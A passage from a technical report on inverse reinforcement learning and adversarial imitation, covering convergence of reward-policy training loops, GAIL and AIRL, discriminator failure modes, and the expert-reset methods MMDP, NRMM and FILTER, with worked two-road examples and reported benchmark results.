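After n rounds, the average is within 0.7/n of the driver's 0.7, but no single policy gets closer than 0.3. Ren and colleagues therefore prove their guarantee for the mixture of all the policies. Keeping only the best policy in this example produces a learner that always takes the ring road.

The reward does not have to jump between its extremes. The 2021 paper *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* uses the expert's occupancy minus the learner's average occupancy as the reward, and shows that the loop is then the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which minimises a convex function by solving a series of linear problems. In the example, this reward is 0.7 minus the learner's average. It has the same sign as before, so it produces the same policies, but it shrinks towards zero. The mixture of policies therefore matches the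 driver, but the final reward does not explain the driver's behaviour, as in the last round of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

In larger games, averaging can be very slow. In fictitious play, which Brown introduced in 1951, each side best-responds to the average of the other's past play. Robinson proved in the same year that these averages converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, and Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the remaining error shrinks like 1/√t after t rounds. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved this with a game of ten actions per player in which the error shrinks only like t^(−1/3), even though no ties occur after the first step. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then showed that for every whole number k ≥ 2 there is a game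 in which the error shrinks like t^(−1/k). Their game for k = 8 has 76 actions per player, and reducing the error tenfold takes about 100 million times as many rounds. These games were built to be slow and do not come from IRL, but they rule out any useful general guarantee of how fast fictitious play converges.

Smaller reward steps do give a guarantee. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for a convex set of rewards, the error of the average reward after K rounds is at most the combined regret of the reward and the policy, divided by K. Regret is how much better the best single fixed choice would have done over the same rounds. For bounded rewards that are linear in features, gradient steps keep the reward's regret to the order of √K, and solving for the optimal policy each round adds none. The error bound therefore shrinks as 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. In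 the example, w would stay closer and closer to 0, while p would still jump between 0 and 1.

### Gradient steps for both sides

Suppose instead that both sides take small steps of size η, and ignore the limits on w and p for now:

```
reward:   w ← w + η(0.7 − p)
policy:   p ← p + η·w
```

The two updates can happen simultaneously, each using the old values, or in turns, with the policy step using the new w. With η = 1, and starting from p = 1 and w = 0, the difference shows within a few rounds:

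| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous: p | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| Simultaneous: w | 0 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| In turns: p | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| In turns: w | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

With simultaneous updates, the squared distance from equilibrium, (p − 0.7)² + w², doubles every round. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that in general it grows by a factor of 1 + η² per round, where η is the step size. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't stop it. At η = 0.1, one trip around the equilibrium takes 63 rounds and increases the distance by 37%.

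Taking turns produces a closed cycle. The policy passes through 0.7 twice in six rounds, but each time w is not zero, so the next update moves it away again. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, explain the difference by comparison with continuous motion, which would circle the equilibrium at a fixed distance. A simultaneous step follows the tangent of that circle and lands outside it. Alternating steps instead preserve a slightly modified distance, which in the example is

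```
(p − 0.7)² + w² − η·w·(p − 0.7)
```

For η below 2, the points where this expression has a given value form an ellipse. The loop stays on that ellipse, so it remains bounded but does not settle. When η is 2 or more, the curve is no longer closed and the loop can diverge.

The difference between alternating and simultaneous updates remains when the limits on probabilities are restored. Wibisono, Tao and Piliouras (2022), in *Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games*, study mirror descent, a generalisation of gradient descent that can keep probabilities valid. They show that the average regret after K rounds is at most on the order of K^(−2/3) when the players take turns, compared with K^(−1/2) when they update simultaneously.

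A small change to the gradient step makes the policy itself converge, without averaging. In optimistic gradient descent, each side takes twice its current gradient and subtracts the previous one, which anticipates the other side's next move:

```
w ← w + 2η(0.7 − p) − η(0.7 − p_previous)
p ← p + 2η·w − η·w_previous
```

At η = 0.1, this method shrinks the distance from equilibrium by about 0.5% a round, whereas plain simultaneous steps increase it by about 0.5%. Convergence is fastest at η = 0.5, where the distance shrinks by roughly 30% a round, and the loop diverges above about 0.58. *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (Anagnostides and Penna, 2020) gave the first tight analysis of when this method is stable. Daskalakis and colleagues also tried the more familiar fix of training one side many times for each update of the other. This narrowed the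 cycles more than their other modifications of plain gradient descent, but did not end them.

Even where the optimistic method converges, it converges to w = 0, the degenerate solution.

### Adding entropy

Now give the policy an entropy bonus with α = 1, and solve the inner loop exactly. The soft-optimal policy is

```
p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))
```

At w = 0 the learner takes each road half the time, so a zero reward no longer fits the driver. The reward update is unchanged, but it is now gradient ascent on the log-likelihood. The loop raises w from 0 until p = 0.7, at w = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, and settles there with one policy and a reward that explains it.

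The entropy bonus also determines how large the reward steps can be. Near the solution, an error of δ in w changes p by p(1 − p)δ = 0.21δ, so one round turns the error into

```
new error = (1 − 0.21·η) · δ
```

With η = 1, the error shrinks by 21% a round. At η = 4.8, it nearly vanishes in one step. Larger steps overshoot, but the error still shrinks as long as η is below 2/0.21, or about 9.5. At η = 10, the loop ends up alternating between w = 0.30, where the learner takes the ring road 57% of the time, and w = 1.56, where it does so 83% of the time. Solving the inner loop exactly does not prevent this cycle.

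A smaller entropy weight α makes the policy more sensitive to the reward and lowers the largest stable reward step in proportion. At α = 0.1, reward steps above about 0.95 make the loop unstable.

Entropy also stops the outward spiral of simultaneous gradient steps. If the policy step includes the gradient of the entropy bonus, the error near the solution shrinks by about 2% a round at η = 0.1. Related results hold for a wide class of games. According to the survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), an optimistic method with entropy weight τ converges to the equilibrium of the regularised game at a rate of 1 − ητ per round, provided η is no larger than either 1/4 or 1/(2τ + 2). In that result both players have an entropy bonus, whereas in the example only the policy does.

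### A policy that lags behind

In practice, the inner loop often stops early. Suppose that in each round the learner's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), move only 10% of the way towards their soft-optimal value, w, and the reward then takes a step of size 2 using the new policy. The initial values are w = 0 and p = 0.5.

The learner takes the ring road too rarely at first, so w rises. The policy adjusts slowly, and w keeps rising while p is below 0.7. By round 9 the learner takes the ring road 70% of the time, like the driver, but w has reached 1.97, more than twice the correct value. The policy overshoots as a result, reaching 78% in round 16, several rounds after w has begun to fall. Near the solution, each oscillation lasts about 31 rounds, and the error halves only about every 13 rounds.

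Stopping at round 9 would look like success because the policy's behaviour matches the demonstrations. But a new policy trained to convergence on that round's reward would take the ring road 88% of the time. A policy lagging behind its reward may also partly explain why the reward that guided cost learning produced for a pouring task worked so poorly for a new policy. Finn and colleagues attribute that result to limited exploration.

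With an exact inner solve and the same reward step, the error would halve every 1.3 rounds. The lagging loop may still take less computation, because bringing the log-odds 99% of the way to their target takes 44 of these partial policy steps. A nearly exact inner loop therefore takes about 56 of them to halve the error, compared with 13 for the lagging loop.

The oscillation disappears when the reward step is below about 0.12, because the policy can then keep up with the reward. Zeng and colleagues' convergence theorem for single-loop training also relies on the reward changing more slowly than the policy. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez, 2020) shows that, for a broad class of games, some finite ratio of learning rates is enough for stability around a suitable equilibrium.

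The order of the updates also matters here. If the two updates run in parallel, so that the reward update uses the policy from before the policy's latest step, the lagging loop becomes unstable at reward steps above about 4.8, half the limit for an exact inner solve. Alternating was steadier than updating both sides at once in both comparisons, so alternation by itself is not the cause of instability. The loop failed to settle, or settled slowly, because the policy had no entropy bonus, the reward steps were too large, or the policy was only partly trained.

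### Neural networks, sampling noise and exploration

A real policy is rarely a single number that can be changed freely. When both the reward and the policy are neural networks, the game is generally no longer convex for one side and concave for the other, so the guarantees for averages and step sizes no longer apply. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) analyses a class of such games and concludes that reaching the intended solution, if it happens at all, is "more of an accident" of where training starts. Averaging also helps less, since Daskalakis and colleagues consider it prohibitive to average the weights of networks trained against each other.

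The example also assumes that the learner's visit frequencies are known exactly. Suppose instead that the algorithm estimates p from 20 trips per round. With entropy, an exact inner solve and reward steps of size 2, w keeps fluctuating around 0.85 with a standard deviation of about 0.25. Steps of size 0.2 reduce the standard deviation to about 0.07, but they need roughly 16 rounds rather than 1.3 to halve an error. When data are noisy, the largest stable step is therefore usually not the best one.

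Finally, the learner in the example never has to search for the roads. Ren and colleagues describe a small decision tree in which the reward always places one point at the leaf the expert reaches and a second point at one of the other three leaves. When the learner finds the second point, the next reward update moves it to a neighbouring leaf, and the learner has to search the whole tree again. In a deep tree, each change of reward can therefore require a long search, even if the reward steps themselves are well chosen.

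## GAIL and AIRL: a discriminator as a reward that keeps changing

Guided cost learning produced both a reward and a policy, and for the hardest tasks Finn and colleagues advised keeping only the policy. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why an algorithm should then learn a reward at all. Their method, GAIL, instead uses a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a state-action pair came from the expert or the learner. The policy earns reward for behaviour the classifier attributes to the expert. GAIL still alternates between updating the reward and training the policy, but its reward describes only the difference between the expert and the current learner, so it changes whenever the learner does.

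### From a penalty on rewards to a classifier

Ho and Ermon started from maximum-entropy IRL, let the reward be any table of numbers, and subtracted a convex penalty ψ(r) that discourages some rewards:

```
max over r  { E_expert[ Σₜ γᵗ r ] − max over π ( E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ r ] + H(π) ) − ψ(r) }
```

They proved that solving this problem for r, and then training a policy to convergence on the result, gives the same policy as solving

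```
min over π  { − H(π) + max over r [ Σ_(s,a) (ρ_E − ρ_π)·r − ψ(r) ] }
```

The expression in square brackets is the imitation gap under the reward that most favours the expert, minus the penalty. It depends on the learner's policy only through that policy's occupancy measure, so it measures how far the learner's visit frequencies are from the expert's. Each choice of ψ gives a different measure of distance.

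Without a penalty, the reward can magnify any mismatch without limit, so the learner has to match the expert's occupancy measure exactly. That would be a mistake with only a few recordings, because the learner would have to avoid every state-action pair that happens to be missing from them. If ψ instead allows only rewards that are weighted sums of a few features, the learner minimises the distance between feature counts, as Abbeel and Ng did. This works in large environments but misses any difference that the features do not capture.

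Ho and Ermon's own penalty allows any positive reward and is high when the expert's state-action pairs get rewards close to zero. With this penalty, the square bracket becomes

```
max over D  { E_expert[ log D(s,a) ] + E_π[ log(1 − D(s,a)) ] }
```

with both expectations discounted as before. This is the objective of an ordinary classifier, where D(s,a) is the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round.) The best classifier is D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), and its score is, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. This divergence is zero only when they are equal, and it is never infinite.

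GAIL is a single-loop method because each iteration runs the current policy to collect trajectories, takes one gradient step on the discriminator, and then takes one policy step with the reward −log(1 − D). The policy step uses trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far the new policy can move from the old one. This keeps a noisy gradient from changing the policy too much.

The two-road example shows how this reward behaves. The driver takes the ring road on 70% of mornings, and the discriminator is the best possible one for each learner:

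| Learner's use of the ring road | Reward for the ring road | Reward for the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 70% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.58 | 1.39 |

When the learner goes from using the ring road too little to using it too much, the reward for the centre triples, although the driver's habits have not changed. When the learner matches the driver, D is 1/2 everywhere and the reward is the same for both roads.

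Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. They trained an expert on each task's true reward, recorded it, and kept about 50 state-action pairs per trajectory. They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and with a neural-network version of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching:

| Task and number of recorded trajectories | Behavioural cloning | Feature matching | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
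| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner), 4 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Ant (four-legged walker), 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid, 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

GAIL did worse than behavioural cloning on Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. With four trajectories it scored −67, compared with −11 for cloning. A small entropy bonus improved its score to −32. Ho and Ermon used no entropy bonus on any other task. GAIL needed few demonstrations but many simulator steps, with 25 million each for HalfCheetah and Ant and 75 million for Humanoid. Training the experts on the true reward had taken about as many.

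### AIRL: recovering a reward from the discriminator

A finished GAIL discriminator cannot serve as a reward for a new policy, because it outputs 1/2 for everything. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward would remain. Their method, AIRL, builds the current policy's own action probabilities into the formula:

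```
D(s,a) = exp( f(s,a) ) / ( exp( f(s,a) ) + π(a|s) )

reward = log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s)
```

Here f is a neural network, not the shaping function from the start of this report. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so the policy that maximises this reward is soft-optimal for f, with α = 1. When training succeeds, D is again 1/2 everywhere, but now this means that exp(f) = π_E, the expert's policy, so f ends up as log π_E instead of becoming flat.

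But log π_E is the reward that Cao and colleagues' formula gives for v = 0, and it contains nothing beyond the expert's behaviour. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward g and a shaping term built from a second network, h:

```
f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)
```

In a deterministic environment, the expert's log π equals r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the true reward and V is the soft value. This matches AIRL's g + γh(s′) − h(s) if g is r and h is V. Fu and colleagues proved that g then equals the true reward up to a constant, provided that the true reward depends only on the state and the environment links its states in a certain way.

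The proof works because almost no shaping is possible when the reward must depend only on the state. Suppose a driver at a junction can turn left or right. If the shaping function had different values on the two streets, the shaped reward at the junction would depend on the turn, and g cannot represent such a reward. The shaping function must therefore have the same value on both streets. If chains of such junctions connect all the states, the shaping function has the same value everywhere and changes the reward only by a constant. The drawback is that g cannot represent a reward for an action, such as a penalty for hard braking, unless the state records the action.

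Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. It recovered the true reward with g(s) but a shaped one with g(s,a). After the transition probabilities changed, a policy trained on the shaped reward did only slightly better than random. They then learned a reward from a simulated ant with four working legs and used it to train an ant with two disabled legs. Training on the state-only reward gave a score of 130, compared with 316 for the true reward. GAIL's policy scored −59 when transferred directly to the disabled ant.

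The restriction also lowers performance when the environment is the same in training and testing. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward, about the same as the expert's 1,811, but only 892 with a state-only reward.

AIRL also inherits a problem from guided cost learning. Fu and colleagues' derivation shows that the discriminator's gradient equals the likelihood gradient only if the policy is already soft-optimal for f, and a single policy step between discriminator updates does not ensure that it is.

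### What goes wrong during training

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms train a critic, a network that estimates the future return from each state, and use it to improve the policy. In adversarial imitation, the rewards that make up this return keep changing. Suppose the discriminator outputs D = 0.4 for every state-action pair. Each step then has a reward of 0.51, and with γ = 0.99 an endless trajectory has a return of 51. If the output rises to 0.5, the return of the same trajectory rises to 69. The critic has to relearn its estimates even though neither the environment nor the behaviour has changed.

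Ho and Ermon had expected that starting from a behaviourally cloned policy would speed up GAIL considerably. When Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tried this in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, the cloned policy usually got worse soon after training began, because an untrained critic and discriminator were guiding its updates. The overall gain was very small on most tasks.

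A discriminator can also be too accurate. A few hundred recorded pairs are easy for a neural network to memorise, and early in training the learner behaves nothing like the expert. The discriminator then gives all of the learner's pairs a D close to zero. GAIL's reward is 0.010 at D = 0.01 and 0.001 at D = 0.001, so better and worse attempts get almost the same reward. AIRL's reward still separates them, at −4.6 and −6.9, but both are strongly negative. Fu and colleagues blamed this kind of overfitting for the failure of an earlier design, which classified whole trajectories instead of single steps and scored −671 on HalfCheetah.

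The sign of the reward matters because many tasks can end early, for example when a robot falls over. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) that GAIL and AIRL implicitly give zero reward after an episode ends. GAIL's reward is always positive, so the learner gains by prolonging the episode, whereas AIRL's is mostly negative early in training, so the learner gains by ending it quickly.

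Kostrikov and colleagues illustrated the first case with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. A learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. The best discriminator for these two trajectories gives a reward of 0.69 for moving from 1 to 2, 1.10 for reaching the goal and 0 for going back. With γ = 0.99 the returns are

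```
expert:   0.69 + γ·1.10                          = 1.78
learner:  0.69 + γ·0 + γ²·0.69 + γ³·1.10         = 2.44
```

The detour earns more than the expert's own route, much like the bicycle that rode in circles for its shaping reward.

On tasks where staying alive is the goal, the same bias makes an algorithm look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every input and trained a policy for Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. The policy was trained without any demonstrations, but it reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning.

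### Which fixes help

Kostrikov and colleagues correct the bias by adding an absorbing state, which the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator is trained on this state in both the expert's and the learner's data, so it learns a reward for having finished. In two tasks with a simulated robot arm, reaching a block and pushing one block next to another, GAIL's reward without absorbing states failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. With absorbing states, the arm learned both tasks quickly.

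Their algorithm also reduces the amount of practice by storing past transitions in a replay buffer and reusing them. On average, it needed about a tenth as many steps as earlier methods. Each time it draws a transition from the buffer, it recomputes the reward with the latest discriminator. This removes outdated rewards from the data but not from the critic's existing estimates. The discriminator trains on the buffer too, so it compares the expert with a mixture of all past policies instead of the current one. Importance weights could correct for this, but Kostrikov and colleagues left them out because the weights are hard to estimate and can have high variance. The algorithm also uses a gradient penalty, which penalizes steep changes in the discriminator's output between similar inputs.

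Papers usually introduce several such changes at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them matter. Orsini and colleagues built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and used it to train over 500,000 agents. They tested ten tasks with 11 demonstrations each, using the simulated robots above and a five-fingered hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. In the main experiments they drew settings at random and reported the 95th percentile of the scores for each choice, which is roughly the best score a researcher could expect from 13 random settings. The score was the policy's true return averaged over training, so it reflected how fast the policy learned as well as how good it was at the end.

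Without absorbing states, GAIL's positive reward did much better than the others on tasks where good behaviour makes episodes longer. Adding absorbing states removed that advantage. Algorithms that reuse old data needed far fewer steps than proximal policy optimization (PPO), a successor to TRPO that mostly does not reuse it. The discriminator also did best with the largest possible replay buffer of the learner's past behaviour. Mixing the expert's recordings into the policy's training data had almost no effect, but on Humanoid even one expert transition for every 256 of the learner's was harmful.

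Gradient penalties helped less than earlier work had suggested. On the four easiest tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant), training reached excellent results without regularising the discriminator, although a previous study had called gradient penalties necessary there. Regularisation helped on Humanoid and the hand tasks, but the gradient penalty did no better than dropout or weight decay, which are standard in supervised learning. Spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can amplify differences between inputs, was slightly better than all three.

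A low learning rate for the discriminator worked as a substitute for regularising it. Without regularisation, the best rate was 10⁻⁶, 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. With a gradient penalty, spectral normalisation, dropout or weight decay, the rate made little difference. Doubling the number of discriminator updates slightly improved results on the hand tasks, so more discriminator training did not always hurt.

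AIRL's changes to the discriminator did not improve the policy. The shaping term made little difference, and including log π made the policy worse, mainly with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from old data. Orsini and colleagues note that Fu and colleagues had introduced both changes to recover a transferable reward, which the study did not measure.

Human demonstrations changed some of the conclusions. On the door and hammer tasks, training on recordings of people required more regularisation, smaller discriminators and lower learning rates than training on recordings of trained agents. GAIL's reward also overtook AIRL's. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is because the people took as long as they liked, while the learner's episodes all lasted exactly 200 steps, so an exact match may have been impossible. GAIL's divergence remains finite under such a mismatch, while the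 divergence behind AIRL's reward can be infinite. Two tasks are weak evidence for this, but most papers in the field test only on recordings of trained agents.

### Oscillation and proofs of convergence

Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, used control theory to study why GAIL's scores oscillate. They modeled training as a continuous process and proved that, if the policy has an entropy bonus, training cannot settle at the desired point, where the learner matches the expert and D = 1/2 everywhere. All actions earn the same reward at that point, so only the bonus influences the policy, and it makes the policy more random. In the two-road example with an entropy weight of 0.1, the learner would settle at 67% on the ring road instead of 70%.

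This proof explains why the result is slightly wrong, but not why training oscillates. Without the entropy bonus, the intended state is a resting point, and Ho and Ermon trained without the bonus on eight of their nine tasks. The classifier's objective also adds some damping. In the two-road example, simultaneous steps of size 0.1 without entropy shrink the error near the solution by about 13% per round, whereas the error grew with the plain reward weight w. The oscillations in practice therefore probably come from what the example leaves out, such as neural networks, sampling noise and a critic that lags behind.

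Luo and colleagues then designed a controller, which adds a term to the policy's update and another to the discriminator's to pull both towards the intended state. They proved that training with the controller converges from any starting point near that state, but only in a simplified problem where the policy's actions do not affect later states. The policy's term also requires the expert's action probabilities, which the algorithm is trying to learn. The practical version, C-GAIL, therefore keeps only the discriminator's term, a penalty proportional to (D − 1/2)², and has no convergence guarantee even in the simplified problem.

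The penalty still worked well in experiments. Luo and colleagues added it to Kostrikov and colleagues' algorithm and trained on five simulated tasks, with four demonstrations and five random seeds for each. Training converged five times faster on Hopper and twice as fast on HalfCheetah, and the range of oscillation shrank by a factor of more than three on Walker2d and about ten on Ant. Adding the penalty to plain GAIL raised the score on Ant from 2,087 to 2,411, close to the expert's 2,408, and reduced the standard deviation from 187 to 21. AIRL scored −121 in the same comparison, although it had come close to the expert on Ant in Fu and colleagues' tests. Baseline scores differ between papers in many other cases too.

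Luo and colleagues also review proofs that adversarial imitation converges without a controller. Minshuo Chen and co-authors proved in 2020 that GAIL reaches a stationary point, where the gradients vanish, but the learner need not match the expert there. Proofs that the learner reaches the expert's behaviour assume either independent samples from an environment that is linear in known features, or an objective that is strongly concave in the reward parameters. Neural networks trained on a robot's consecutive movements meet neither condition. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of imitation algorithms in a single set-up, and their main recommendation was to consider non-adversarial methods.

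### The reward that remains when training stops

Almost all of these scores measure the policy that trained alongside the reward. A stricter test is to freeze the reward, train a new policy on it from scratch, and score that policy on the true reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using rewards learned from preferences instead of demonstrations. In their set-up, a policy produces short clips of behaviour, a simulated judge picks the better of two clips, and a network learns a reward that predicts the judge's choices. The policy then trains on the new reward and produces more clips, so reward fitting and policy training alternate as they do in IRL.

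On HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the policy trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. They learned ten rewards at each setting and trained five new policies on each reward. More training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse. They attribute this to a well-trained policy producing mostly good clips, so the reward network is trained on few examples of the poor or mediocre behaviour that every new policy starts with.

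A smaller experiment shows a different cause of failure. An agent earns reward for staying in the inner of two rooms, and the original policies seldom left it, so the reward network had little data about the outer room. In some runs, it accidentally assigned a very high reward to a state there. New policies went to that state and earned almost none of the true reward. Averaging five separately trained reward networks reduced these accidental peaks, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original one. Training the original policy for longer did not cause significantly more failures here, so the HalfCheetah result may not be general.

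Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, found similar failures with demonstrations. In their simplest task, a point has five steps to reach the centre of a square, and four demonstrations approach the centre from different directions. AIRL learned an X-shaped reward, high along the four demonstrated paths and uniformly low elsewhere. They attribute this to the maximum-entropy objective, which raises the reward where the expert went and lowers it where the learner went instead. Such a reward separates the expert from the learner but does not show which direction leads to the goal from a new starting point.

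Their alternative, BC-IRL, judges the reward by the policy it produces. The algorithm takes one policy step on the current reward and measures the squared difference between the new policy's actions and the expert's. It then differentiates this error through the policy step, to find how the reward should change so that the next step brings the policy closer to the expert. The learner's own exploration enters the calculation, so the reward has to be useful away from the demonstrations as well. The table gives the average squared distance from the goal at the end of an episode:

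| Method | Policy trained with the reward | New policy, same starting points | New policy, new starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Maximum entropy, computed exactly | none | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Guided cost learning trained a perfect policy, but its reward was useless even for the original starting points. AIRL's reward worked for those and failed only on new starting points. The exact maximum-entropy method has no partly trained policy or discriminator to destabilise it, yet its reward did not generalise either, which supports Szot and colleagues' view that the objective is at fault. But the averages come from only three runs, and the standard errors for AIRL and the exact method on new starting points are larger than the averages themselves. AIRL's reward did favour the right goal, since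 new policies given three times as much training eventually found the X and followed it to within 0.08 of the centre.

On a simulated robot arm with 100 demonstrations, AIRL's reward could still train good policies after a moderate change in the task, but not after a larger one. Szot and colleagues recorded the demonstrations with targets inside a cube with 0.2-metre sides. When they enlarged the sides to 0.4 metres, new policies trained on AIRL's reward reached 94% of the targets, while AIRL's original policy reached 57%. At 0.55 metres, the new policies reached only 34%, slightly fewer than the original policy's 38%. New policies trained on BC-IRL's reward reached 76% at that size. BC-IRL still alternates between updating the reward and the policy, and it needs policy updates that can be differentiated with respect to the reward, which rules out soft actor-critic.

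## FILTER: making policy training cheaper by starting from the expert's states

Adversarial imitation uses the demonstrations to train the reward, but usually leaves the policy to find good behaviour by trial and error. Swamy and colleagues argue that this makes imitation needlessly hard. Copying an expert should be easier than learning a task from scratch, yet IRL copies the expert by repeatedly solving the harder problem. They keep the reward-policy loop but reduce the work of training the policy in its inner loop by starting some or all training episodes in states taken from the demonstrations, a technique known as expert resets.

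### How long the search can take

Swamy and colleagues consider a tree with |A| actions available at each step and a horizon of T steps per episode. Every action leads to a different branch, so there are |A|^T end points. The expert always turns left. Each candidate reward is 1 at a single end point and 0 elsewhere. A learner that starts at the root has no information about which branch to take, so in the worst case it has to try every end point. The number of interactions with the environment therefore grows as |A|^T, whether the learner trains on the latest reward or on the average of all rewards so far.

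Resetting the learner to the expert's states makes this tree easy to search. If there are two actions and the reward is at the expert's end point, the learner can start at the last junction on the expert's path and try both turns, then do the same at the junction before that, and so on back to the root. With T = 50, this takes 2 × 50 = 100 trials.

For problems in general, Swamy and colleagues prove that with expert resets one round needs at most on the order of

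```
T³ · |A|² / ε²
```

interactions, times a logarithmic factor, where ε is the error that the round may leave. The formula allows for (T|A|/ε)² sampled trajectories of up to T steps each. With two actions, T = 50 and ε = 0.1, it gives 5 × 10⁷, compared with 2⁵⁰ or about 10¹⁵ for the search from the root, leaving out constants and logarithms.

### Two algorithms and their price

The first algorithm, Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming (MMDP), trains a separate policy for each time step, working backwards from the last. To train the policy for step t, it places the learner in a state that the expert visited at step t and picks a random action. The policies already trained for the later steps then finish the episode. From many such samples, MMDP chooses the policy for step t with the smallest worst-case imitation gap across the possible reward functions. This replaces the single large game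 between reward and policy with T small ones, in each of which the policy makes only one decision.

For a task with 1,000 steps, MMDP would have to train 1,000 policies. No-Regret Moment Matching (NRMM) trains a single policy for all time steps instead. In each round it picks a time step at random, places the learner in one of the expert's states from that step, tries a random action and lets the current policy finish the episode. It then chooses the reward that best separates the current policy from the expert, scores the new samples with that reward, and retrains the policy on the samples from all rounds so far.

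Both algorithms train faster but can produce larger errors. Suppose a learner has a 5% chance of making a mistake at the first step of a 50-step episode. If it does, it can't recover and loses 1 at every step, so it loses 2.5 per episode on average. With expert resets, only one training episode in 50 begins at the first step, so the average training error is 0.05/50 = 0.001. The loss is T² times that, where T is the episode length, and Swamy and colleagues prove that it can't be more than T² times the training error. If every training episode began at the ordinary start, the training error would be 0.05 and the loss only T times as large.

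This changes the comparison of 5 × 10⁷ with 10¹⁵. An error of 0.1 per round permits a final loss of up to 0.1 × 50² = 250, but with rewards between −1 and 1 no policy can fall more than 100 behind in 50 steps, so this bound guarantees nothing. The lower bound of 10¹⁵ is for finding a policy that gets at least half of the tree's best return of 1. Guaranteeing that would require ε = 0.0002. The formula then gives about 10¹³ interactions per round, or 6 × 10¹⁴ for MMDP's 50 rounds, which is only slightly fewer than 10¹⁵. The advantage of resets becomes clear in longer tasks. At T = 100, the same calculation gives about 10¹⁷ interactions with resets and 10³⁰ without.

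Behavioural cloning has the same T² worst case and needs no interaction. Swamy and colleagues argue that their algorithms will still often do better, because the learner's training episodes show where its own later mistakes lead. In their example, an agent moves along a grid with three rows and must keep out of the bottom one, while the expert always stays in the middle. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step sometimes moves down by mistake. Behavioural cloning copies the expert's first step straight ahead, so a slip at the second step takes the agent into the bottom row. MMDP samples episodes that include the slip, so it learns to move up first, and the slip then only takes the agent back to the middle.

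### Mixing expert resets with ordinary starts

FILTER (Fast Inverted Loop Training via Expert Resets) combines the two kinds of training. With probability α, an episode uses an expert reset, and otherwise the learner starts in the usual place. Setting α = 1 gives NRMM, and α = 0 gives ordinary IRL. If ε is the average error on the expert's states and ε_RL the average error on ordinary episodes, then at least one of the policies that FILTER produces satisfies

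```
loss relative to the expert  ≤  min( ε · T² , ε_RL · T )
```

With T = 50, ε = 0.001 and ε_RL = 0.1, the two terms are 2.5 and 5, so the guarantee is 2.5, the smaller of the two. It cannot be used to choose α. Swamy and colleagues could not prove a stronger guarantee because a small error on a mixture of starting states does not ensure a small error on either kind of state.

They tested FILTER on three simulated walking and running robots and on two large mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross. In the walking and running tasks, every algorithm had 25 demonstrations. Behavioural cloning would have matched the expert with that many, so they made the tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. The baseline was GAIL improved with the optimistic updates and gradient penalty described earlier, both of which FILTER also used. Over ten runs per method, FILTER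 found good policies faster than the baseline in four of the five environments.

A reset probability of α = 0.5 worked better than α = 1 for the robots. Swamy and colleagues suspect that a robot also needs to practise accelerating from a standstill before it can match the expert's gait. In the mazes, where the main difficulty is finding the way, α = 1 worked best. Gradually lowering α during training was no better than keeping it at 0.5.

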